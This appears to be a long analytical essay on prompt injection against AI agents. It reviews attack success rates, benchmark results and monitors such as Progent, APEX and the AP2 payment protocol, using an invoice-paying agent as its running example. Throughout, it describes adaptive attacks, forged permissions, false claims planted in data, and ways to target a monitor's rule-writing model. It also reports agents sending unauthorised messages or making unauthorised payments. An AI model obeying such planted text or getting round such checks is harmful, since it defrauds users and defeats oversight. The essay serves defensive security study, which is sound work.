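For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.7% after one try to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred, more slowly than independent tries would predict. A simple model accounts for the difference. Suppose that a share *s* of scenarios are vulnerable, that each try at a vulnerable scenario succeeds with probability *q*, and that the other scenarios never fail. The success rate after *n* tries is then

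*s* × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

After a hundred tries, nearly every vulnerable scenario should have failed, so *s* is about 0.63. The figure for one try then gives *q* = 0.047 / 0.63 ≈ 0.075. For ten tries, the model predicts 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) ≈ 34%, close to the measured 33.6%.

Three measurements can't prove that the model is right, and real scenarios surely vary more than it assumes. If it is roughly right, an attacker with a hundred tries will almost certainly succeed in the vulnerable scenarios and gain nothing by retrying in the rest, though a different kind of attack might work there. The finance director can't know in advance which group the invoice agent belongs to.

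It isn't clear how far the attacker in this test adapted between tries. The Decoder attributes the figures to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, while Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to adaptive tests of coding agents. Anthropic has reported the benchmark and the coding-agent tests as separate tests.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many victims, and may not care which attempts succeed. If each email has a 0.2% chance of working, sending one to each of 1,000 companies gives two successes on average, even if the outcomes are correlated.

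### How the newest models do

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. The table shows the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
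|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

This is a large improvement on Opus 4.5, although the tests may differ, since Anthropic's report on Sonnet 5 mentions a new injection benchmark. Anthropic also published the comparison, so the figures for Meta's and OpenAI's models come from a competitor.

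No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software across 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, the true rate for similar scenarios could be as high as 2.3%. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on the version of Claude released in June 2026, with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

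Progress hasn't been uniform. In its system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5's result on Gray Swan's benchmark as the best yet, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the card for playing down a decline in how well the model and its safeguards block injections. Both can be true, because a model can improve on one kind of task and get worse on another. The most relevant test for a company is the one closest to its own agent's work.

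OpenAI's figures leave open whether training against one attacker protects against others. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections from an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which is closer to what worked for image classifiers than MetaSecAlign's training was. OpenAI says this made the model highly resistant to GPT-Red, and TechRepublic reported a failure rate of about 0.05% against GPT-Red's direct attacks. On Gray Swan's indirect injections, GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5. Direct and indirect attacks differ, so this isn't a clean test of whether the training generalises, but the contrast is a reason to prefer results from attackers that the developer didn't train against.

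*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October 2026 results for the next version, GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its failure rate on indirect attacks was 2.87%, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. OpenAI also describes its larger model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

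The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *FrontierBreach* uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and generates attacks from real incidents. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from finding them. Still, the result suggests that a model can look perfect on short tasks and fail on longer ones.

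All these numbers will date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

Attackers are also improving. In 2025, human attackers outperformed the search program that Nasr and colleagues built. OpenAI has since tested its attacking model, GPT-Red, on a copy of an earlier indirect injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and human testers in 13%. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but someone else could train a similar model. Defences tested only against humans or a weak attacking model now need to be tested again.

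### Three targets in a monitored agent

An attack on an agent with a monitor has to succeed twice. The model must propose the harmful call, and the monitor must allow it:

P(success) = P(proposed) × P(allowed | proposed),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The attacker can target the agent's model, any other model that helps decide what the monitor allows, or the code that carries out the check.

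For the first target, a designer should assume that a determined attacker will succeed. This is pessimistic for any single email sent to the newest models, but a boundary is supposed to hold even when the model fails. Leong's gate did so, blocking every forbidden deletion that the models attempted. The second factor is more important to measure, and it depends on the other two targets.

Many monitors contain a second model. In Progent, for example, ordinary code checks each tool call against a list of permissions, but a language model writes the list. By default, that model can also add permissions after reading tool results, so an attacker can try to use those results to get the model to allow a harmful call. For the invoice agent, the attacker might send an email that makes a payment to a new account look like a normal, approved part of the task.

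Progent reports that its defence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. It also reports tests of attacks designed to target the rule-writing model, with a simulated user who approved every change. These attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time with GPT-4o.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the rule writer. They used the first eight user tasks in three AgentDojo settings, paired each with every injection task in its setting, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised. The utility figures below come from the runs with AgentDojo's standard attack.

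| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defence | Utility with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one, which might mean that Progent is robust or that the attack was poor. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording aimed at the rule writer also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't run the adaptive attack on an agent without Progent, which could have tested this.

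The published results don't establish what share of harmful calls Progent allowed. The 4.2% attack success rate on Slack would mean that it allowed about a fifth of them if the agent proposed the harmful call in 20% of cases, but 84% if the agent proposed it in only 5%.

The workspace result is weak evidence about Progent, because Qwen ignored the planted instructions even without a defence. Excluding workspace, the mean attack success rate is 38.7% with no defence. With Progent, it is 6.4% under the standard attack and 4.0% under the adaptive one. In banking, however, the adaptive attack did better. The rates there correspond to 8 successes, against 4 for the standard attack, each out of 216 attempts (eight user tasks by nine injection tasks, run three times). The rise of 1.8 percentage points is larger than either of the reported standard deviations (0.7 and 1.3), although Narisetty and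 colleagues call it smaller than one standard deviation. Four extra successes could still easily be chance.

They emphasise that the results varied little between runs, but they repeated the same cases with the same attack and with the agent's randomness turned off. The small variation shows that the measurement is repeatable, but a different attack could still give a very different result. This test used one template, while Nasr and colleagues' search program could revise its wording up to 800 times per case.

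Progent also reduced utility under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. On Slack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without Progent. Some of the security may therefore have come from blocking too much, since a monitor that blocks legitimate calls will also block some harmful ones by accident. A better rule writer than a 7-billion-parameter model might avoid much of the lost utility and many of the extra calls. It might also be harder for an attacker to manipulate, or easier if it adjusted its rules to circumstances more readily.

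Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on this same approach, so a good result for Progent helps their business. They are open about this and most of the weaknesses, and describe the test as one small data point.

Like Progent, three other monitors can rely on a model. ToolFence uses one to add unforeseen permissions, KAIROS can use one to judge the actions it holds back, and AttriGuard uses one when a call's arguments change. Each should be tested the way Nasr and colleagues tested the detectors, with a search program that learns after every try whether the attack got past the model. For the most important limits, the finance director can avoid the problem by letting the extra model tighten the rules but never loosen them.

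### Attacking the check itself

The third target differs from a model because rewording or resending an email doesn't change the result of a comparison with the supplier list. If the code is correct, the success rate is zero for any number of tries, but if it has a mistake, the first person to find it can use it every time until somebody fixes it. An average attack success rate therefore describes the check poorly, because an attack's success depends on whether the code has a mistake.

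To find one, an attacker searches over unusual inputs rather than persuasive wording. Examples from earlier tests include the link that led out of Leong's temporary folder and the record dated in the future. Automated search works well because the program returns a clear result for each input. Software testers already do this with fuzzing, in which they feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones it mishandles.

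Testers can also remove the agent's model from the experiment and send the harmful calls directly to the monitor. P(proposed) is then 1, so the result measures only the monitor. This would have resolved the uncertainty about Progent's Slack result if the rule-writing model still read the attacker's text. It also takes less compute than running a full agent thousands of times.

Testing designs like CaMeL requires different tasks. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their study because its planner never reads the outside text, so their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the cases they selected. This counts in CaMeL's favour, but it also means that the most thorough adaptive study didn't test it. Nasr and colleagues recommend using tasks in which the agent's next step must depend on what it reads, where such designs either lose utility or let some outside influence in.

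Narisetty and colleagues propose a broader test for all monitors of this kind. The attacker would optimise the wording of the attack, try to get false provenance labels accepted, try to persuade the person who approves held actions, and look for leaks through errors or timing. The testers would measure attack success, utility, overhead and how often the system requests approval. Narisetty and colleagues knew of no independent study that had applied such a test across several systems. They plan to look next at attacks that use only actions the agent already has permission to take.

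## What harm can an attacker do without breaking a valid boundary?

An attacker can do any harm that a valid boundary permits. Suppose supplier B, which is on the finance director's list, emails the invoice agent a 1,900-euro bill for 40 chairs it never delivered. The amount is below the 2,000-euro cap, the account number matches the list, and the email carries supplier B's genuine signature, so every check passes and the agent pays. The same weakness appeared in Leong's sandbox, where hostile text led agents to delete files inside the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials.

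### A true signature on a false claim

The email makes several claims, and the signature settles only one of them.

| Claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Supplier B sent this email | The signature |
| Supplier B is asking for 1,900 euros | The email itself |
| The company ordered 40 chairs | The company's purchase order |
| The chairs arrived | The warehouse's delivery record |

A supplier has the authority to say what it is charging, but not to decide what the company ordered or received. An agent that pays based on the email alone lets supplier B decide all three.

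The supplier list still helps, because the money can only go to supplier B's own account. A stranger who breaks into supplier B's mailbox gains little from the false invoice, so the culprit is probably someone at the supplier. The cap is weaker than it seems because it applies to each payment separately. Forty false invoices for 1,900 euros each would cost the company 76,000 euros without any single payment exceeding the cap.

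### What AP2 signs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, applies signed boundaries to agents that shop. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and tells developers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol is therefore meant to limit what a hijacked agent can buy.

Version 0.2 of AP2 has two kinds of signed record, called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant which items the agent may buy. A payment mandate shows the user's wallet provider and the payment processor whom the agent may pay, how much, and from which card or account. Either kind can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase, while an open mandate sets conditions, called constraints, for a purchase the agent has not yet found.

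According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the final cart and approves both closed mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, the process is longer:

1. The agent drafts open mandates from the user's request, and the user approves them on the trusted surface. They contain the agent's public key, so that a thief can't use them without the matching private key.
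2. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs it.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that cart. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed cart and another that ties it to the open mandate.
4. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate before it releases a payment token, and the merchant checks the checkout mandate before it completes the sale. Both must use ordinary code, and must refuse a mandate that contains a constraint they don't recognise.

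In one example in the documentation, the user allows one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for at most $200, and the agent buys them for $199. Other constraints can limit the payment method, the date, the number of repeat purchases and the total budget. If *m* is the most the agent may spend at a time, *n* the number of purchases and *B* the budget, then

loss ≤ min(*n* × *m*, *B*).

If a boundary allows twelve purchases of up to $50 each and sets a total budget of $400, an attacker who stays within it can cost the user at most $400. These constraints are optional, so the limit applies only if somebody sets them.

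The bound also assumes that the agent can't use a one-off mandate twice. AP2 forbids the agent from signing a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. But wallet providers and payment processors aren't required to refuse the duplicate, only allowed to, even though the protocol treats the agent as untrusted. The documentation also defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, then gives an example with a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied the example could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

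### The choice before the signature

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested what a dishonest merchant could do to AP2's sample shopping agent through product descriptions alone. They ran version 0.2's code but use the older names "intent", "cart" and "payment" mandates. FARIGATE, which makes software that checks AP2 mandates, associates those names with version 0.1. The open mandates now do roughly what the intent mandate did.

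| What the description changed | Model | Success | Why the signatures didn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 | The lookup happens before any mandate exists |
| The items, prices or payee in the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 | The sample agent for users who are present sets no constraints |
| Which of the displayed products the agent chose | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 | The cart matched the shop's listing exactly |

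The descriptions in the first two rows contained orders for the agent, while those in the third contained only a false claim, such as that the cheaper product was no longer available. The high rates came after three rounds of rewording, which raised success from 32% to 90% for the lookup and from 14% to 56% for the cart. The false claims worked only 23.3% of the time on the older Gemini model used in the first two rows.

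Louck and colleagues criticise the empty constraints in the second row, but a user who is present is supposed to inspect the cart before approving it. The experiments had no human participants, so we don't know how many users would have noticed an extra item or a strange payee. A more expensive product at its correct price would be harder to spot, because the cart would contain no errors.

Constraints work when someone sets them. Louck and colleagues applied two of AP2's constraints to corrupted purchases by 27 models. A list of allowed payees rejected all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. But the ceiling let through all 597 carts in which the merchant had added an item without changing the total. The test didn't include AP2's constraint on items, which should catch such carts because it requires the cart to match the user's list exactly.

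That constraint could also stop the third attack if the user lists a single acceptable product, but then the user has already chosen the product. If the list includes both the cheap and the expensive product, the merchant can still influence which one the agent picks. The agent also drafts the list, so a description that misleads it early enough could affect what the user is asked to sign.

Better models don't reliably solve the problem. Across 17 Google models, the false facts succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time, with a rate of 61.9% for the large Gemini 2.5 Pro. An initial result of zero for that model was wrong because a 300-token limit cut off its answers before they named a product. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for Claude Opus 5. Resistance is therefore possible, but a payment protocol doesn't control which model each customer uses.

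How the false claim reached the assistant also made a large difference. When Louck and colleagues pasted it into the chat, Google's consumer assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the claim, the two most effective wordings each changed its recommendation in 12 of 12 trials, while the same page without a claim never changed it. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance.

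### Tying the cart to the listing

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, which adds three checks outside the model.

- *Payment methods.* The agent can request a payment token only for the user who is logged in. The token works once, for one cart and one merchant.
- *Cart.* Software records the products and prices that the shop displayed. It rejects a cart with an unlisted item, a changed price, too large a quantity, a wrong total or a different payee.
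- *Choice.* If the user set no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request, the software asks the user to confirm.

The first two checks blocked the attacks they were designed for and raised no false alarms, because they compare identities and numbers and don't interpret text. As expected, they rejected none of the 68 carts in which a false fact had changed the choice. The third check flagged all 68. When users made legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it also interrupted all 16 who had given no budget and none of the eight who had given one.

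Louck and colleagues conclude from this that a stated budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing protection, which seems wrong. If the user allows $150 and a false claim moves the agent from $90 shoes to $140 shoes, the software treats the budget as approval and no longer asks the user about the switch. The budget still limits the loss. Louck and colleagues do acknowledge that the check misses a promoted product that costs no more than the alternatives, and an unwanted accessory sold as part of a single item.

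A-VIP also relies on an accurate record of what the shop displayed. Its threat model assumes an honest shopping agent, but AP2's doesn't, so ordinary code rather than the agent would have to make the record. A-VIP also scans product descriptions for suspicious text, but two language models that could see the scanner's verdicts got 79% of the instructions to alter the cart past it. Louck and colleagues sensibly treat the scanner as secondary.

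### Will agents always be vulnerable?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that the problem isn't limited to orders hidden in data. The paper extends contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, to an agent's actions. The theory holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its context, which includes who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which people share it. Likewise, whether it is appropriate for an agent to pay an invoice for 40 chairs depends on whether the chairs arrived, even if the invoice is identical either way. An attacker can therefore make a harmful action look appropriate by supplying false context.

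In the main experiment, the user asked an email assistant only to read or summarise messages, and the attacker tried to make it send one. Fixed attack emails succeeded 0.67% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. When another copy of the model rewrote the emails after each failure, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, with up to three runs of 15 attempts each. The best emails worked without further changes 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The most common trick was a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission.

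The 96.7% shows how badly a model can judge by itself, but not that the judgement is impossible. The forged permission arrived in an email from someone else, and the harness had that information and could have recorded it in a provenance label. A monitor that issued no permission to send email would have refused the call however the model judged the forged permission. Instead, the system prompt left the model to decide when sending was appropriate.

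A second experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had no attacker. A colleague's email contained one request that the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Many of these failures happened because nobody had stated a limit on messages to outsiders. When the user added that such messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

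The word "always" rests on a short theorem. Imagine two situations that look exactly the same to the invoice agent. The chairs arrived in one and not in the other. Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays, given what it can see. It has to be the same in both situations, so

P(pays the false invoice) + P(refuses the genuine one) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more. A more capable model doesn't help, because the necessary information is missing.

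The proof is correct, but it assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say in an appendix that some deployments may have no such pair, and that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. If the agent can look up the warehouse's delivery record, and the attacker can't alter it, the agent can tell the two situations apart. The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title does, that an agent will remain vulnerable wherever a decision depends on a fact it can't verify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect such cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

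The theorem also counts errors without weighing their cost. If one invoice in 1,000 is false, paying all of them loses an average of 1.90 euros per invoice, whereas refusing all of them would leave every supplier unpaid. A reliable check is worth making if

cost of the check < *f* × *L*,

where *f* is the share of invoices that are false and *L* is the loss from each. The difficulty is that *f* depends on the attacker. A supplier who learns that the company pays without checking can send more false invoices.

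### Changing the facts of a task

Most benchmarks test whether planted text can redirect an agent to a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for attacks that corrupt the task the agent is already doing. It counts planted text as an injection if the text is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, even if the text gives no order.

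One of Zhang and colleagues' cases is a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts it at $1,074.99. The buyer has no authority over the amount, so the false figure is an injection. If the user had asked only what the buyer was claiming, the buyer would have been the right source. When a source with authority over the subject makes a false statement, Zhang and colleagues call it "misinformation" and note that detecting it normally takes independent evidence.

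By this definition, the bill for the chairs could be an injection or misinformation, depending on the director's instructions. If the director tells the agent to pay only what the purchase order and delivery record support, the bill is an injection that the agent can detect. If the director tells it to pay whatever supplier B charges, the bill is misinformation, and the agent has not been told to consult anything that would contradict it.

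The benchmark has 90 cases in office work, software development and an online marketplace. For each case, Zhang and colleagues wrote several texts meant to cause the same harmful result. Some give an order, while others cite an invented policy, misstate the current situation or misinterpret a figure. The team ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models, and the table gives averages across the models.

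| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, removing suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, also checking the agent's plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| ARGUS, checking evidence for each action | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

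Progent's permission rules made little difference because the attacks used tools that the task needed. In a closer look at two of the models, Progent blocked only 8 of 116 harmful calls. An attacker could, for example, cause a permitted refund to go through for the wrong amount.

CaMeL had the lowest attack rate, but its agents did so little work that the figure isn't very informative. Its rules required amounts and recipients to come from trusted fields, but many of these tasks depend on information the agent finds along the way. DRIFT's removal of suspicious text offered a much better compromise. It cut the attack rate from 15.0% to 2.4% when attacks directly stated the attacker's objective, but only from 18.6% to 12.1% when they made false statements about the current situation. A false statement can read like ordinary evidence, which makes it harder for a filter to recognise.

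The models in this test were older than the best available by late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best without a defence, at 11.1%. Newer models may do better, as Opus 5 did with false product claims, but they can't detect misinformation that nothing in their context contradicts.

### Gaps in the user's own permission

*APEX* (2026) offers a useful way to sort these attacks, by whether the user's task allows the action and whether it allows the information behind the action to influence it.

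| Type of harm | Example with the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The task doesn't allow the action | An email leads the agent to pay an account that isn't on the list |
| The task allows the action, but not this influence on it | The user asks for a payment on the invoice's due date, and an unrelated email makes the agent pay early |
| The task allows both, and the result is still harmful | The user asks the agent to pay supplier B's invoice, and the invoice is false |

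The defence, also called APEX, deals with the first two. Before the agent reads any outside text, APEX turns the user's request into a fixed contract that lists the permitted actions and where each of their arguments may come from. It then refuses any proposed action whose arguments it can't derive from those sources. It also places decoys, which are unpredictable strings, in outside content where no permitted step would pick them up, and checks each proposed action for them. If a decoy appears in a proposed payment, the agent must have used information that the task didn't allow.

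No attack succeeded against APEX on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% of attacks succeeded on the sixth. With no attacks present, it completed 86.6% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 88.7% for an undefended agent. It also stopped every attack in three sets of adaptive tests. In one, attack success against an undefended agent rose from 41% to 86% once the attacker adapted. Most of the tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both the agent and the defender. On at least one benchmark, most of the protection came from the contract check, and removing it raised attack success from zero to 57.6%.

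The zeros don't cover the false invoice, because *APEX* excludes the third type of harm from its threat model. Its example is a user who asks for a reply based on an email thread that the attacker partly wrote. *APEX* calls this a gap in the user's own authorisation, which only a task-specific rule can close. The system also has trouble with requests such as "do the to-do items in this email", because the contract has to exist before the agent opens the email. When several permitted values fit an argument, a model chooses among them, and the guarantee assumes that it chooses correctly.

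### Harm through text alone

An agent can do harm without calling any tool that changes something. In 38 of the 90 cases that Zhang and colleagues built, the damage was in free text, such as the body of an email or the note that closes a dispute. A monitor has no list of true sentences to check such text against. In the web page tests, the shopping assistant recommended the more expensive product but bought nothing. A user who trusted it would have made the purchase themselves, with a valid signature.

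Planted text can also weaken a boundary without breaking it. Suppose the finance director asks the agent to summarize dealings with supplier B, and text planted in the supplier's emails leads the agent to leave out two disputed deliveries. Believing the supplier is reliable, the director signs a new boundary that raises the cap to 10,000 euros. This meets the definition of "inviolable" because only the issuer changed the limit, but the attacker influenced the issuer's decision.

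Provenance labels help somewhat. The software could show the director that the summary relies mostly on supplier B's own emails, and link each statement to its source. But the labels wouldn't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. To find an omission, the director would have to open the company's own delivery records or ask for a second summary made only from them.

### What further protection costs

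The director could narrow the boundary from any payment of up to 2,000 euros to supplier B to one payment of up to 1,900 euros for a particular order, made only after delivery. The agent would then refuse the false invoice. But somebody has to write a limit for every order, and the agent will also refuse genuine invoices when a shipping charge or a price changes. As with any boundary, no one can be sure of having written every rule that matters.

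Total budgets limit the damage from repeated fraud. With a budget of 10,000 euros a month, supplier B could collect on five false invoices of 1,900 euros, and the monitor would reject the sixth. It would also reject other suppliers' invoices once the remaining 500 euros ran out, so a dishonest supplier could delay payments to honest ones. Separate budgets for each supplier would prevent this but add more limits to maintain.

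A delay makes some actions reversible. If the agent scheduled each payment for two days later, the accounts department would have time to cancel it, though suppliers would have to wait and the company might lose discounts for prompt payment. Software can likewise hold draft emails in an outbox and deleted files in a recycling bin, but a delay can't undo the leak of a secret that the agent has already sent.

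Getting money back may be difficult. AP2 keeps mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes, and they can show which cart the merchant signed and who approved it. AP2 doesn't require the signed cart to include the product description that the agent read, so the false claim may be missing from the record. In that case, the valid signatures would support the merchant.

Independent confirmation deals most directly with the false invoice. Ordinary code can compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and release the payment only if all three agree. The confirmation has to come from someone other than the person making the claim. In the shopping tests, Claude Opus 5 sometimes checked a suspicious stock claim with the merchant, which was better than accepting it but still relied on the dishonest party's answer. Comparing invoices with other documents also requires good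 records. A consultant's advice, unlike a shipment of chairs, doesn't pass through a warehouse that can record its arrival, and an employee who colludes with the supplier can record a delivery that never happened.

When no record can settle a fact, the remaining option is to ask a person. AP2 lets a merchant or wallet provider that can't verify a constraint return the decision to the user, who then approves the final purchase directly. This takes time and removes much of the benefit of having an agent, and frequent requests cause approval fatigue. The request should include evidence, such as "no delivery recorded". Ordinary code would have to take that line from the warehouse's records, since a model that had read the supplier's email might leave it out.
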